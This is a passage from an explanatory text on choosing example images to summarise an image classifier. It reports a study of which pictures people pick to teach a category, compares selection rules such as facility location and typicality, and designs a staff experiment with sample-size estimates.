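Another way to judge a selection method is to compare its choices with the examples people pick to explain a class to someone else. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, asked 24 adults to imagine teaching trainees to recognize alien species. Each species was a series of pictures in which one creature gradually changed into another. Participants could choose one, two or three pictures from each series to teach with.

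When people could choose only one picture, they most often picked the midpoint of the series, but in just 26% of cases. The next most common choices were the two ends, at 12.5% each. When they could choose two, they most often picked both ends, and when they could choose three, they most often added the midpoint.

Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with four selection rules, using neural network embeddings to measure similarity. The table shows how far each rule's picks differed from people's, averaged over two measures: the pictures' distance from the midpoint and from one another.

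| Selection rule | Two pictures | Three pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The most typical pictures | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Facility location | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| The most varied pictures | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Facility location plus variety | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Typicality did by far the worst, because it picked three nearly identical pictures from the middle of the series. Facility location, the similarity version of k-medoids, came much closer to what people chose because it scores how well the pictures cover the class together. Adding a reward for variety improved the match for two pictures. Facility location on its own tends to pick pictures just short of the extremes, while people often chose the extremes themselves.

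The most popular set of three resembles a prototype with two criticisms, because the ends are the least typical members of the series. That fits Kim and colleagues' view that people need to see more than typical examples. But these ends are the limits of a smooth range with no clusters or errors. A person who picks them might not pick a toy plane unrelated to the other nine pictures.

The experiment also recorded which examples people chose when teaching, but didn't test whether anyone learned from them. The recipe and Kannada experiments both suggest that people are poor judges of which examples help them, though their instincts about teaching may still be good.

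### A test the inspector could run

The airport could test a summary on its own staff before relying on it. Staff would predict the labels that the classifier gives to new pictures, including enough mislabeled ones that they couldn't do well by assuming the classifier is always right. One group would see no examples beforehand. The other groups would each see the same number of pictures, either random ones that the classifier labels "airplane", prototypes, or a mix of prototypes and criticisms. If staff who saw prototypes predicted no better than those who saw random pictures, the airport could skip choosing prototypes.

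The scores should be separate for pictures the classifier gets right and pictures it gets wrong, because a summary could raise one score and lower the other. The staff should also label each picture themselves, so the airport can see whether the examples distort the staff's judgment, as the neighbors did in the baseball experiment.

Such a test needs more people than most of these experiments had. In Ford and Keane's study, the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 11 or 12 points. If the airport's staff varied as much, the airport would need about 80 people in each group, each judging 36 pictures, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. With only ten people per group, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points, which is larger than the gain from criticisms in the original pilot.
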